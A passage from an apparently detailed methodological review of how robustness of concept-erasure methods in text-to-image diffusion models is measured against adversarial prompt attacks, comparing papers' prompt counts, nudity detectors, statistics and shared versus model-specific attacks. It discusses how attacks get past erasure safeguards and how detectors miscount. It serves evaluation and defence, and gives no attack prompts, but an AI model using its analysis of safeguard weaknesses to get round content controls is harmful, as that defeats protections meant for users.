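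UCE and RECE are exceptions here as well. In Yoon and colleagues' P4D column, the rates for these methods fit 98 and 56 out of 147 but no count out of 151. Jain and colleagues' table is also four prompts short for both methods. Two labs are unlikely to have made the same omission by accident. Jain and colleagues followed RECE's evaluation pipeline, and Yoon and colleagues took their ASR measure from the same paper, so shared code that skips four prompts is a plausible cause. A change to the P4D file between runs would be a much weaker explanation.

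### Which differences could explain the gaps

For Ring-A-Bell, different prompts are the most likely cause of the discrepancy. SAFREE's 11.4% apparently comes from the list of 79 prompts, while the results in both later papers are consistent with the public lists of 95. The detector was probably different as well. Jain and colleagues used an older version of NudeNet for this attack and counted only four exposed body parts, as the original Ring-A-Bell paper had done. Counting fewer body parts should lower the ASR, so it can't explain a rise from 11% to between 36% and 56%, but the older version may be more sensitive to those four parts.

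The two later papers report different results even on the public list with 16 tokens. Jain and colleagues report 55.8%, or 53 successes out of 95, while the other paper reports 45.3%, or 43 out of 95. Each list comes with an evaluation seed, so two faithful runs should differ by less. A difference in seeds, sampler settings or detector rules could by itself account for the ten pictures.

On UnlearnDiffAtk, the prompts are a less likely explanation, because the rates in both tables are consistent with a set of 142 prompts. MMA-Diffusion has had only one public list, of 1,000 prompts. Something about the scoring or the image generation must have changed. The unmodified model's rates are identical in the two papers: 98.7% on P4D, 95.7% on MMA-Diffusion, 69.7% on UnlearnDiffAtk and 17.8% on I2P. If Jain and colleagues' detector had flagged fewer pictures, these rates should have been lower in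 their paper too.

Jain and colleagues state that they ran every method themselves on these four sets. If that includes the unmodified model, the match means that the prompts, seeds and detector were the same and the labs must have set up all the unlearned models differently, which would be a strange coincidence for nine methods with public code. They may instead have copied the unmodified model's row from the SAFREE paper. This looks more likely, because the row's four figures have one decimal place, while nearly all the others in those columns have two. If they did copy it, the row can't be compared with the ones below it, and a stricter detector could account for the lower ASRs of all nine methods.

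But a stricter detector should also have lowered SAFREE's ASR on P4D, which rose slightly, from 38.4% to 40.8%. Perhaps SAFREE performed worse in the re-run and the detector hid it. SAFREE is sensitive to settings in a way that most of the other methods are not. It replaces the encoded prompt with a filtered version for only part of the sampling process, and the number of steps is

filtered steps = 10 · sigmoid(1 − similarity)

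rounded to a whole number, where the similarity is between the original and the filtered prompt. The sigmoid function gives 0.5 for an input of 0 and 0.73 for an input of 1, so the filter is active for five to seven steps as the similarity goes from 1 to 0. The total number of sampling steps does not enter the formula. Yoon and colleagues timed SAFREE with 100 steps, and Jain and colleagues timed their own method with 50. If the attack tests used the same settings, the filter covered 5% to 7% of the process in the original and 10% to 14% in the re-run. This could have changed SAFREE's results considerably, but it has no bearing on ESD or UCE.

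The published numbers aren't enough to separate these causes. Yoon and colleagues promise "all the information needed to reproduce the main experimental results" in their reproducibility statement, and they supplied their code. But their description of the experiments gives no prompt counts for the attack sets and refers to Gong and colleagues for the ASR. Saved images would settle much of this, because both teams could run their detectors on the same set. Any difference in the published results that the detectors didn't explain would then have to come from the prompts or the image generation.

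Claims of progress over SAFREE depend heavily on which SAFREE figures a paper uses. *PurifyGen* (2025), which also needs no training, claims to outperform earlier training-free methods on public benchmarks. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026), an add-on for existing safeguards, reports a 72.2% relative reduction in SAFREE's attack success rate on MMA-Diffusion. That would leave a rate of about 16% starting from Yoon and colleagues' 58.5%, but about 10% starting from Jain and colleagues' 36.4%.

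### What else the counts turn up

In Jain and colleagues' main table, every Ring-A-Bell rate, including those copied from the original paper, matches a whole number out of 95 prompts, except UCE's 12.61% on the 16-token list. The nearest possible rate is 12/95, or 12.63%, so 12.61% is probably a typo.

In their tests of individual components, adding other kinds of guidance to negative prompting gave rates of 7.44%, 10.63%, 13.82%, 19.14%, 23.40% and 24.46%. Each rate matches a count out of 94, and none matches a count out of 95, so negative prompting is missing one prompt here, as it is on three other sets in the main table.

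Missing pictures matter more in the style tests. Earlier papers used 20 prompts per artist, which should give rates in multiples of 5%, and most of Jain and colleagues' rates for the removed artist follow that pattern. But after the removal of Van Gogh, GPT-4o recognised him in 41.17% of the pictures for TraSCE, 47.36% for negative prompting and 52.63% for SAFREE. Those rates fit 7 out of 17, 9 out of 19 and 10 out of 19. If GPT-4o had recognised Van Gogh in all three of TraSCE's missing pictures, TraSCE would have scored 10 out of 20 and lost its lead over negative prompting. There may be an innocent explanation, since a model acting as the judge sometimes refuses to answer or names nobody on the list, and a script may then leave the picture out. Because a refusal is neither a success nor a failure, papers should report how often this happens.

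The check can't detect a valid number in the wrong place. Jain and colleagues' main table gives negative prompting an ASR of 17.89% on the 77-token prompts and 34.74% on the 16-token prompts. A later table, on the effect of a higher guidance scale, swaps these two figures. The text then describes a rise from 17.89% to 57.89% on the 16-token prompts, when the starting point should be 34.74%. All of these rates are possible with 95 prompts, so the error is visible only when the two tables are compared. Correcting it doesn't change the conclusion that a higher guidance scale makes negative prompting less robust.

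### How much chance could account for

Even a perfect count is an uncertain estimate of how a model would respond to other attack prompts of the same kind. On the 77-token Ring-A-Bell list, Jain and colleagues report 1.05% for TraSCE (1 of 95 pictures) and 2.10% for MACE (2 of 95), so the twofold difference comes from one picture.

The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. The textbook formula takes the observed rate p and adds and subtracts 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n). For one success in 95, that gives a range from −1.0% to 3.1%, which is impossible at the lower end. The Wilson interval avoids this problem:

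[p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96. It gives 0.2% to 5.7% for one success in 95 and 0.6% to 7.4% for two. Even a method with no successes at all has an interval that reaches 3.9%, so an ASR of 0% on this list does not mean that the concept is gone.

Small tests are also common for concepts other than nudity. In *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026) removed one type of flower or breed of dog at a time and measured how often a classifier still recognised it. Every rate in those tests is a multiple of 4%, which suggests 25 pictures per concept. The classifier still recognised camellias in 12% of pictures with their method and 0% with RECE. At that sample size, those rates are three pictures and none, with Wilson intervals of 4% to 30% and 0% to 13%, so the test doesn't establish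 which method removes camellias more thoroughly.

Sampling error, however, does not explain why SAFREE and RECE swapped ranks. On MMA-Diffusion's 1,000 prompts, the margin of error for a difference between two methods is roughly four points. SAFREE led RECE by 9 points in its own paper and trailed by 23 in the re-run. Both gaps are far larger than that margin, so the two tests must have differed systematically.

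These intervals also assume, often wrongly, that the prompts are a random sample from a larger population of attack prompts and that the results are independent of one another. Ring-A-Bell's three lists use prompts of different lengths but come from the same 95 source prompts, so pooling them does not produce 285 independent tests.

### Comparing two methods on the same prompts

When two methods are tested on the same list of prompts, a reader can learn more than the two percentages show, because some prompts make almost every model depict the target concept and others almost none. Suppose methods A and B each generate one picture per prompt from the same list of 95. A depicts the target concept 18 times (18.9%) and B 10 times (10.5%). If the lists had been different, a standard test would give a probability of about 10% for a gap at least this large between two equally robust methods, so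 the gap could easily be chance.

On a shared list, each prompt belongs in one of four cells. In this invented example, the counts are as follows.

| | B blocks the concept | B depicts the concept |
|---|---|---|
| A blocks the concept | 76 | 1 |
| A depicts the concept | 9 | 9 |

Both methods succeeded on 76 prompts and both failed on 9, so only the ten prompts on which they differed help show which is better. B succeeded on nine of those ten and A on one. If the methods were equally robust, each would be equally likely to win any of the ten, and a split of 9 to 1 or more uneven would occur about 2% of the time. This is reasonably good evidence that B is more robust.

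This kind of comparison is called McNemar's test, after Quinn McNemar, the psychologist who proposed it in 1947. It requires the result for every prompt, not just the totals. If A and B had never failed on the same prompt, their rates would still be 18.9% and 10.5%, but they would have differed on 28 prompts, split 18 to 10. A split at least that uneven happens about 18% of the time by chance. The same two percentages can therefore be fairly convincing evidence of a difference or not convincing at all, depending on how many prompts both failed on, which a table of ASRs doesn't show.

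If two methods' totals differ by five prompts or fewer, McNemar's test cannot show a significant difference at the conventional 5% level, whatever the individual results were. Five disagreements, all in favour of one method, give a probability of 6.25%, while six give 3.1%.

Seven methods in Jain and colleagues' table fall within that range on the 77-token Ring-A-Bell list. No attacks succeeded against Unlearn-Saliency or AdvUnlearn, both fine-tuning methods. One attack succeeded against each of TraSCE, Receler and AGE, two against MACE and five against RECE. No two of these seven methods differ significantly at the 5% level on this list. Other lists can separate some of them. On P4D, for example, attacks succeeded on 6 of 151 prompts for TraSCE and 32 of 147 for RECE.

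A shared list makes this test possible, but papers rarely publish the results for each prompt. A file with one row per prompt and a 0 or 1 for each method would be enough. It would contain no explicit images and could identify prompts by row number, so authors could release it even when they withhold the prompts.

### When the released prompts are not a random sample

Confidence intervals and paired tests do not help if a lab releases an unrepresentative subset of its prompts. Suppose a lab creates 1,000 attack prompts. Against a certain model, 300 strong prompts succeed 80% of the time and 700 weak ones succeed 10% of the time. The ASR on the full set is 31%, from 240 strong-prompt successes and 70 weak-prompt successes.

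The lab then releases 400 prompts (all 300 strong ones and 100 of the weak ones). Other researchers test the same model on the public file and count 250 successes, 240 from strong prompts and 10 from weak ones, for an ASR of 62.5%. They have made no mistake, and the model's robustness has not changed.

A larger release doesn't fix this if the lab chooses the prompts in the same way.

| Prompts released | ASR on the released prompts | Margin of error | ASR on all prompts |
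|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 62.5% | ±15 points | 31% |
| 400 | 62.5% | ±5 points | 31% |
| 4,000 | 62.5% | ±1.5 points | 31% |

Adding more prompts to the file narrows the interval around the wrong number. Forty prompts drawn at random would give a less precise estimate, but one centred on 31%.

Selecting prompts distorts the results most when the selection depends on one model's failures. Suppose two equally robust models, X and Y, each fail on 300 of the 1,000 prompts. Their failures are unrelated, so Y fails on about 30% of any group of prompts chosen without regard to Y's results. If the lab publishes only the 300 prompts that defeated X, rerunning the test with the same seeds gives X an ASR of 100% and Y an ASR of about 30%. A paired test would then wrongly indicate, with very high confidence, that Y is far more robust, because pairing removes differences between prompts but doesn't correct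 for how the lab chose them.

Real attack sets show signs of such selection. In Yoon and colleagues' results, unmodified Stable Diffusion depicted nudity for 98.7% of the P4D prompts and 69.7% of the UnlearnDiffAtk list. A rate so close to 100% would be expected if the P4D set had been filtered to keep mainly prompts that work. Such filtering is reasonable for a stress test, since a prompt that fails on the original model is of little use for testing unlearning. But it means that an ASR on P4D measures how a model handles prompts that have already proved effective, not how often that type of attack succeeds overall.

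If a lab clearly explains how it selected the prompts it released, other researchers can correct much of the resulting error. Suppose the lab in the first example labels each released prompt as strong or weak and reports that 30% of the full set was strong. Other researchers can then calculate the two success rates separately and weight them correctly: 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 10% = 31%. The margin of error is about four percentage points, mostly because only 100 weak prompts are available. The labels must be based on something other than the models being compared, such as whether each prompt succeeds on the unmodified generator. The file must also include some weak prompts, because weighting cannot recover the success rate of a group that the lab left out entirely.

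## The same images scored by different detectors

Two labs can give the same prompts to the same model and report very different attack success rates (ASRs) because each lab chooses its own detector. In *TEA*, Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave the MMA-Diffusion prompts to an unmodified copy of FLUX.1-dev, one of the newer Flux generators, and scored the same pictures with two detectors. NudeNet found nudity in 67.9% of the pictures, while LlavaGuard, a newer detector, found it in 11.5%.

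### What each detector looks for

NudeNet detects body parts in an image and gives each one a label, such as "exposed buttocks", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Researchers decide which labels count as nudity and how high the score must be. The current version has nine labels for exposed parts, including feet, armpits and the belly, so a lab that counts all nine measures something quite different from a lab that counts only four explicit ones.

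Suppose NudeNet gives a picture 0.82 for an exposed belly and 0.50 for an exposed breast. A lab that counts only explicit parts will record a successful attack at a threshold of 0.45 but not at 0.6. A lab that also counts bellies will record a success at either threshold.

Q16 is a CLIP-based classifier that labels a whole image as inappropriate or not, without identifying what makes it inappropriate. Jain and colleagues used it to measure violence, which they call a loosely defined concept, and treat the results as only indicative. If a model replaced a bloody scene with a disturbing but nonviolent one, Q16 could still flag the image, which would count as a failure to remove violence.

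LlavaGuard is a vision-language model trained to rate pictures as safe or unsafe and assign each one to one of nine categories. Farashah and colleagues counted a picture only if LlavaGuard rated it unsafe in a category covering nudity or explicit sexual content. Because LlavaGuard gives only one category per picture, this rule could miss a nude figure in a violent scene.

Other papers use vision-language models differently. *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines LlavaGuard with NudeNet, and *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Kil, Nam and colleagues, 2026) uses Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model.

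| Paper | Detector for nudity | NudeNet threshold | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | NudeNet, in an older version for Ring-A-Bell | 0.45 | Four exposed parts on Ring-A-Bell |
| Farashah and colleagues | NudeNet | 0.6, but 0.45 for MMA-Diffusion | A NudeNet detection |
| Xiang and colleagues, main results | LlavaGuard and NudeNet | 0.70, as one of two alternative conditions | Recognisable explicit anatomy |
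| Xiang and colleagues, comparison | NudeNet alone | 0.45 | A NudeNet detection |
| Kil and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B | none | One of four labels per picture |

### False alarms on FLUX.1-dev

Farashah and colleagues' method, TEA, retrains only the text encoder. They put encoders already retrained for Stable Diffusion 3.5 into FLUX.1-dev without further training. NudeNet still detected nudity in 48.1% of the pictures for the Ring-A-Bell prompts, far more than for the other two prompt sets, so they looked at the pictures. Their published examples show clothed people on whom NudeNet flagged skin on the upper chest, midriff and shoulders. They then rescored the pictures with LlavaGuard.

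| Prompt set | Model | NudeNet | LlavaGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMA-Diffusion | Unmodified | 67.9% | 11.5% |
| MMA-Diffusion | With TEA | 12.2% | 0.3% |
| P4D | Unmodified | 58.7% | 20.7% |
| P4D | With TEA | 13.2% | 0.8% |
| Ring-A-Bell | Unmodified | 72.2% | 46.8% |
| Ring-A-Bell | With TEA | 48.1% | 16.5% |

NudeNet flagged 679 of the 1,000 pictures that the unmodified model generated from MMA-Diffusion prompts, and LlavaGuard flagged 115, so the two detectors disagreed on at least 564. Farashah and colleagues suggest that FLUX.1-dev's higher resolution and more realistic skin may trigger false alarms from NudeNet. That is plausible, but they give only examples of false alarms without counting them, and they provide no human labels to show how many pictures LlavaGuard missed.

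The choice of detector changes which prompt set looks more dangerous. NudeNet detects nudity more often in images from MMA-Diffusion prompts than in those from P4D prompts, while LlavaGuard detects it more often in the P4D images.

False alarms matter most when unlearning works well. If t is the true share of pictures that show nudity, r the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of harmless pictures that it wrongly flags, then

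reported ASR = r · t + f · (1 − t)

A detector that flags 90% of nude images (r = 90%) and 20% of other images (f = 20%) will flag 76% of the images from an unmodified model that produces nudity 80% of the time, which is close to the true rate. For an unlearned model that produces nudity 2% of the time, the same detector will flag 21.4% of the images, and nearly all of those are false alarms. Readers can't correct for this by subtracting a constant, because f depends on what the unlearned model draws in place of nudity. A model that draws people in swimwear will set off more false alarms than one that draws landscapes.

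This makes it hard to rank good methods with similar scores. On MMA-Diffusion, TEA scores 12.2% with NudeNet and the rival method DES scores 13.0%, a difference of eight images in 1,000. Farashah and colleagues report LlavaGuard scores for TEA and the unmodified model but not for DES, so we can't tell whether TEA would still lead with LlavaGuard.

### A stricter definition of nudity

Xiang and colleagues re-scored the competing methods. They count an attack as successful only if the picture shows recognisable female breasts or nipples, genitals, an anus or bare buttocks. A male chest, underwear or a suggestive pose isn't enough, and heavy blur counts as successful removal.

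To apply this definition, they ask LlavaGuard two questions, one about visible anatomy and one about whether the picture as a whole is a nude. The margin for each question is the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no". A picture meets the definition if the anatomy margin is at least 1.0, the composition margin is at least about 1.64, and either the anatomy margin reaches 2.5 or NudeNet's confidence reaches 0.70. The rule therefore partly depends on NudeNet.

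The results under the UnlearnDiffAtk attack differ greatly from those NudeNet alone gives at a threshold of 0.45. STEREO, in the table below, is a fine-tuning method that alternates between searching for attacks and removing the concept again.

| Method | Combined rule | NudeNet alone |
|---|---|---|
| VisualErase | 0.0% | 30.5% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 25.4% |
| Unlearn-Saliency | 0.0% | 13.4% |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.7% | 23.2% |
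| RECE | 2.1% | 63.4% |
| ESD | 5.6% | 76.1% |
| UCE | 7.7% | 78.9% |

VisualErase, the paper's own method, ties for first under the combined rule but comes fourth when NudeNet scores the images. The four weakest of the seven methods have nearly the same rates in both columns, so the detectors' results differ mainly for the best methods. Each row compares the two detectors fairly, but the rows don't all cover the same cases. VisualErase's 30.5% is 36 of 118 cases, while the rates for Unlearn-Saliency, AdvUnlearn, RECE, ESD and UCE fit a total of 142 cases, not 118.

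Some of the 36 detections are clearly mistakes. The published examples include armour, puppets and unrelated objects. Whether others are mistakes depends on what "removing nudity" means. VisualErase sometimes draws clothing over the body and sometimes a censor-style blur over the explicit parts. Xiang and colleagues count the blurred figure as a success, but someone running a children's service might not, and for that person NudeNet's detection would be correct.

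Xiang and colleagues chose the combined rule's thresholds using 83 pictures with clear human labels. The labellers did not know which model had produced each picture. The rule found 15 of the 19 pictures with explicit anatomy and wrongly flagged none of the other 64. Because the sample is small, the Wilson interval for the share of explicit pictures it catches runs from 57% to 91%, and the rate of false alarms could be as high as about 6%. Testing the rule on the same pictures used to tune it also tends to make it look more accurate than it is, and the set contains no borderline cases.

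Even so, the zero for VisualErase is fairly convincing by the paper's own definition. If the rule misses 4 in 19 explicit pictures, it would miss both of two explicit pictures only about 4% of the time. The 118 cases may include one missed explicit picture but are unlikely to include many, unless the rule does worse on this model's pictures than on the calibration set.

The choice of detector doesn't change which method does best against TINA+, an attack that uses no prompt and instead tries to recover the concept by inverting an image. VisualErase has by far the lowest ASR, at 0% under the combined rule (next lowest 39.0%) and 19.5% with NudeNet (next lowest 73.7%).

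### When the picture falls apart

False alarms make unlearning look less effective than it is, and ruined pictures can have the opposite effect. Kil and colleagues report that NudeNet and Q16 often classify meaningless noise as safe. To address this, the researchers use Qwen3-VL-8B to sort each picture into one of four groups: safe, partial violation, full violation or not relevant. For nudity prompts, "not relevant" means the picture contains no human figure.

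The extra category changes the ranking considerably. These are the counts for some of the methods on the 79-prompt version of Ring-A-Bell, calculated from the published percentages. EBSG is the paper's own method.

| Method | Full violation | Not relevant | Safe or partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECE | 0 | 36 | 43 |
| EBSG | 2 | 1 | 76 |
| SAFREE | 9 | 4 | 66 |
| ESD | 11 | 6 | 62 |

Kil and colleagues rank the twelve methods and settings in their paper by the share of safe or partial pictures, and RECE comes eighth. It would come first if the detector checked only whether a picture was a full violation.

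A stress test on SLD used 60 prompts for sexual content, with a built-in limit on SLD's strength removed and the strength turned up to an extreme that nobody would use in practice. None of the four versions produced a full violation, so each would have had a perfect ASR, but between 33% and 85% of their pictures were no longer relevant.

Celebrity tests have the same weakness. When Farashah and colleagues removed celebrities' faces, they noticed that a picture with no face counts as a success, because the detector can't recognise anybody in it. Only 66% to 74% of ESD's pictures of the removed celebrities contained a face, so some of its apparent success came from leaving out the face.

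The case for counting irrelevant pictures against a method is less clear for attack prompts than for ordinary ones. Jain and colleagues point out that many attack prompts are largely random strings of words, with no clear intended picture. A picture without people is a safe and acceptable response to a gibberish prompt. Kil and colleagues' "safety rate" combines whether a picture is unsafe with whether it is useful, and it favours EBSG, which produces few irrelevant pictures on these prompts. Publishing all four counts, as Kil and colleagues do, is better than relying on either ranking.

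### FLUX.1-dev in two papers

These differences help explain why Jain and colleagues report an ASR of 11.8% for the unmodified FLUX.1-dev on the MMA-Diffusion prompts, while Farashah and colleagues report 67.9%. Both used NudeNet with a threshold of 0.45.

A gap of 56 points on 1,000 prompts is too large to be explained by different random seeds. The remaining possible causes are the version of NudeNet, the body parts each lab counted, and image settings such as resolution, number of sampling steps and guidance scale. Farashah and colleagues' evaluation section gives a threshold but no list of body parts. If they counted exposed bellies or male chests and Jain and colleagues did not, that could account for much of the gap, given what NudeNet flagged in their pictures.

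On MMA-Diffusion, LlavaGuard's 11.5% almost matches Jain and colleagues' 11.8%, but on P4D LlavaGuard gives 20.7% and Jain and colleagues report 49.0%. On Ring-A-Bell, Jain and colleagues report 82% to 83%, which is higher than either of Farashah and colleagues' figures. The prompts differ on P4D and Ring-A-Bell, since Farashah and colleagues' percentages fit lists of 121 and 79 prompts, and Jain and colleagues' fit 151 and 95. Even so, the gap of nearly 30 points on P4D makes the match on MMA-Diffusion look like a coincidence.

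Xiang and colleagues' NudeNet results allow a three-way comparison for Stable Diffusion v1.4, because all three papers tested on MMA-Diffusion with a NudeNet threshold of 0.45.

| Model | Jain and colleagues | Farashah and colleagues | Xiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 95.7% | 93.2% | 70.9% |
| UCE | 17.7% | 75.5% | 32.6% |
| ESD | 12.7% | 45.6% | 13.1% |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.0% | 2.1% | 1.7% |

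Jain and colleagues may have copied their figure for the unmodified model from the SAFREE paper, but the other two columns still differ by 22 points for the same model and prompts. For UCE and ESD, the labs may also have used different versions of the unlearned weights. The description "NudeNet, threshold 0.45" doesn't give enough detail to reproduce a result.

Each paper's own comparison can still be sound, but combining their results can mislead. Jain and colleagues report that their method, TraSCE, lowers FLUX.1-dev's ASR from 11.8% to 0.8%, while the TEA paper reports that TEA lowers it from 67.9% to 12.2%. TEA's 12.2% is higher than the 11.8% that Jain and colleagues report for the model with no unlearning, so someone who put both papers' results in one table could wrongly conclude that TEA does nothing.

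### Keeping the old detector or changing it

Farashah and colleagues kept NudeNet for their main results so that readers could compare them with earlier work. This is the best argument for an old detector, but results are comparable only if they also use the same version, labels and threshold. The three columns above aren't comparable even though they share a detector. NudeNet is also small and free, and it shows which body part triggered each decision.

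Vision-language models are better at judging context, such as whether a bare shoulder belongs to someone in an evening dress. To test theirs, Qwen3-VL-8B, Kil and colleagues had twenty participants label 400 pictures, and the published agreement figures cover 328 of them. The model agreed with the human label for 93% of the sexual pictures but only 70% of those about harassment, so it is reasonably reliable for nudity but rather unreliable for vaguer concepts.

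Different vision-language judges can also disagree. For unmodified Stable Diffusion v1.4 on MMA-Diffusion, Kil and colleagues report full violations in 63.8% of pictures, while Xiang and colleagues' combined rule gives 34.8%. The two studies used the same prompts and model, but separate sets of pictures and different definitions of nudity. The judge's version also matters. Researchers can download Qwen3-VL-8B or LlavaGuard and keep using the same copy, but the company behind a hosted model such as GPT-4o can change or withdraw it.

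All three re-scoring studies introduce a new unlearning method, and in each one the new detector makes that method look good. Farashah and colleagues tried a second detector after the first gave them a disappointing result. The new detectors aren't necessarily wrong, and Farashah and colleagues and Xiang and colleagues both deserve credit for publishing the NudeNet figures too. In Xiang and colleagues' test on Taylor Swift, a celebrity detector also recorded eight successful attacks on VisualErase in pictures that they thought didn't resemble her. They kept the original rates, even though these errors counted against their own method. Still, a comparison by people with no method of their own to promote would be more persuasive.

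### What labs would need to keep

Much of this uncertainty would disappear if labs published NudeNet's scores for every picture. For the MMA-Diffusion prompts, a table with 1,000 rows and nine columns, one for each exposed body part, would be enough. Anyone could then recalculate the ASR for any threshold and any list of parts. For FLUX.1-dev, comparing two such tables would show whether the labels explain the gap. Like a list of results for each prompt, the table would contain no explicit images.

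Researchers need the original images to find out how a different detector would have scored them, and regenerating those images takes time and may not give identical results. A lab that can't publish explicit images could still store them privately and run other people's detectors on them on request.

Stored pictures would also let people check the detectors without labelling all 1,000 FLUX.1-dev pictures. They could label a random 100 of those on which NudeNet and LlavaGuard disagree, and estimate how often each detector is right about the disputed pictures, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

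Re-scoring the images can't fix a prompt list that was chosen using a detector. Prompts needed a high NudeNet score to get on the UnlearnDiffAtk nudity list, so some were probably included because of false alarms. When Kil and colleagues ran the list's 142 prompts through unmodified Stable Diffusion v1.4, Qwen3-VL-8B rated only 33.1% of the images as full violations. By that standard, most of the prompts don't produce clear nudity even before unlearning, which leaves an unlearning method little to remove.

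## One shared prompt set, or new prompts for each model

The main weakness of a fixed prompt list is that it contains only attacks somebody has already made, and a better detector can't fix that. A developer can adjust a method until it blocks every prompt on the list, and an attacker can then write a new prompt. Robustness is a worst-case property, because a user who wants a forbidden picture needs only one prompt that works. By this argument, researchers should attack each unlearned model with prompts made for it. But such attacks are slow, hard to repeat, and not equally strong against every method.

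### Two attack success rates

With a shared prompt set, the attack success rate (ASR) is simply the share of the listed prompts that work. A model-specific attack begins with source prompts x₁ … xₙ and searches for new versions of each one:

model-specific ASR = (1/n) Σ 1[the search finds, within its budget, a version of xᵢ that works]

The attack success rate on a shared prompt set is an average over known prompts. The rate with new prompts for each model is usually closer to the worst case, but it can still fall short because the search may miss a prompt that works. If the detector is right, a high rate shows that the model is weak, but a low rate could mean either that the model is robust or that the attack doesn't suit it.

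Zhang and colleagues split the result of UnlearnDiffAtk into two parts. The pre-attack rate is the share of source prompts that work unchanged, and the post-attack rate is the share that work only after the search. The published ASR is the sum of the two. For nudity on ESD, 29 of 142 source prompts worked unchanged (20.4%) and 79 more worked only after the attack, totaling 108 (76.1%).

The split also shows that ESD was much harder to attack than UCE on the Van Gogh test, even though the attack added about as many points for one as for the other. UCE had blocked only 19 of the 50 plain prompts, and the attack got past it on 16 of those (84%). ESD had blocked 49, and the attack succeeded on 15 of those (31%).

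Part of any search's success comes from having many tries. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the optimised text with random text and kept the budget of 40 steps, ESD depicted nudity for 57.7% of the prompts. About two-thirds of the rise from 20% to 76% therefore needed no optimisation. They also tried new random seeds and report 14.0%, but that figure is the average over all tries, so it can't be compared with the others, which count a prompt as a success if any try works.

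### Nine methods under both tests

*DSS* (Gong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) runs both kinds of test on nine methods, including its own method, DSS, which corrects the model's internal features during sampling. Gong, Zhou and colleagues are a different team from the Gong and colleagues who developed RECE.

For the shared test, the team gave every method the same Ring-A-Bell prompts, 1,000 MMA-Diffusion prompts and 200 source prompts from SneakyPrompt, an attack originally aimed at safety filters. These source prompts are direct requests with no attack applied. For the model-specific test, the team ran P4D, UnlearnDiffAtk and SneakyPrompt separately against each method. P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk started from the same 100 I2P prompts, chosen because they produced the target most often. The team used Q16 to check the images for sexual content.

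| Method | Ring-A-Bell (shared) | MMA-Diffusion (shared) | SneakyPrompt sources (shared) | P4D (specific) | UnlearnDiffAtk (specific) | SneakyPrompt (specific) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 97.0% | 93.6% | 95.8% | – | – | – |
| DSS | 2.5% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 13.0% | 19.5% | 17.5% |
| MACE | 3.0% | 2.4% | 6.3% | 30.5% | 52.0% | 19.8% |
| Co-Erasing | 3.0% | 7.2% | 8.0% | 34.0% | 50.5% | 22.0% |
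| SafeGuider | 3.5% | 4.1% | 3.5% | 11.5% | 26.5% | 36.3% |
| ESD | 11.0% | 26.1% | 13.8% | 66.5% | 83.0% | 51.5% |
| Prompt Guard | 17.5% | 55.3% | 42.3% | 68.0% | 76.0% | 63.3% |
| SLD | 25.5% | 18.2% | 15.0% | 52.5% | 37.5% | 69.0% |
| AdaVD | 34.0% | 14.1% | 9.5% | 41.5% | 55.0% | 51.5% |
| Concept Ablation | 85.0% | 31.5% | 17.3% | 54.0% | 66.0% | 43.5% |

The ranking differs between shared prompts and prompts tailored to each model. ESD is fifth of nine on the shared Ring-A-Bell prompts and last under UnlearnDiffAtk, while SLD rises from seventh to third. The attacks and source prompts also differ, so these changes can't be attributed to tailoring alone. Rankings also vary between the two shared prompt sets, with AdaVD eighth on Ring-A-Bell and fifth on MMA-Diffusion.

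SneakyPrompt gives the cleanest comparison because both columns start from the same 200 prompts. Before the attack, SafeGuider, which screens prompts and redirects unsafe ones, did slightly better than MACE, failing on 14 of 400 pictures (3.5%) while MACE failed on 25 (6.3%). After the attack, SafeGuider's failure rate was 36.3% and MACE's was 19.8%. DSS ranked first both times, and SLD fell from seventh place to last. A developer who compared SafeGuider and MACE on the direct requests alone would have picked SafeGuider, which fails nearly twice as often as MACE under this attack.

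Still, a fixed list can predict the ranking under a tailored attack fairly well. DSS, SafeGuider and MACE are the top three on both the fixed MMA-Diffusion list and the tailored P4D attack. Co-Erasing, AdaVD and SLD follow in that order on both, and the bottom three methods are also the same. But the fixed list is a poor guide to the failure rate itself. MACE fails on 2.4% of the MMA-Diffusion pictures, but on 30.5% under P4D and 52.0% under UnlearnDiffAtk. MACE does better than ESD on both kinds of test, but it blocks nearly all attacks only on the fixed list.

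Model-specific attacks also have weaknesses. SLD ranks sixth under P4D, third under UnlearnDiffAtk and last under SneakyPrompt, so a paper that ran only one of these attacks could reach a very different conclusion about SLD from a paper that ran another. One possible reason is that P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk rely on the model's weights, which SLD doesn't change. An attack that doesn't fully account for a sampling-time defence may miss its weak points.

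A tailored attack can succeed less often than an older, shared set of prompts. Concept Ablation's ASR was 85.0% on the shared Ring-A-Bell prompts, but only 54.0% and 66.0% under the tailored attacks P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk. The gap was wider for Van Gogh's style, with ASRs of 93.0%, 45.0% and 63.0%, respectively. The source prompts differ, so this doesn't prove that the tailored searches failed. But a real attacker would use the Ring-A-Bell prompts, so a worst-case claim should use the highest ASR from any attack.

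Gong, Zhou and colleagues also tested their own method, DSS, against three attacks that take account of how it works. For nudity, ASR rose from 19.5% under ordinary UnlearnDiffAtk to 25.5% under the strongest of the three. It rose from 39.0% to 43.5% for weapons and from 13.0% to 25.5% for Van Gogh. The attack that combined the aims of the other two did best on Van Gogh, but with the same budget it did worse than one of the simpler attacks on nudity and weapons. An attacker with more options shouldn't do worse, so the combined search probably ran out of budget before it found the best prompts.

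The resulting prompts made the unmodified model depict the concept between 93.5% and 100% of the time. This control shows that DSS was blocking prompts that ask for the concept, so its low rates don't come from gibberish prompts. No other method in the paper faced an attack designed around its own workings, so these results can supplement the comparison but can't replace any column in it.

### When plain requests work better

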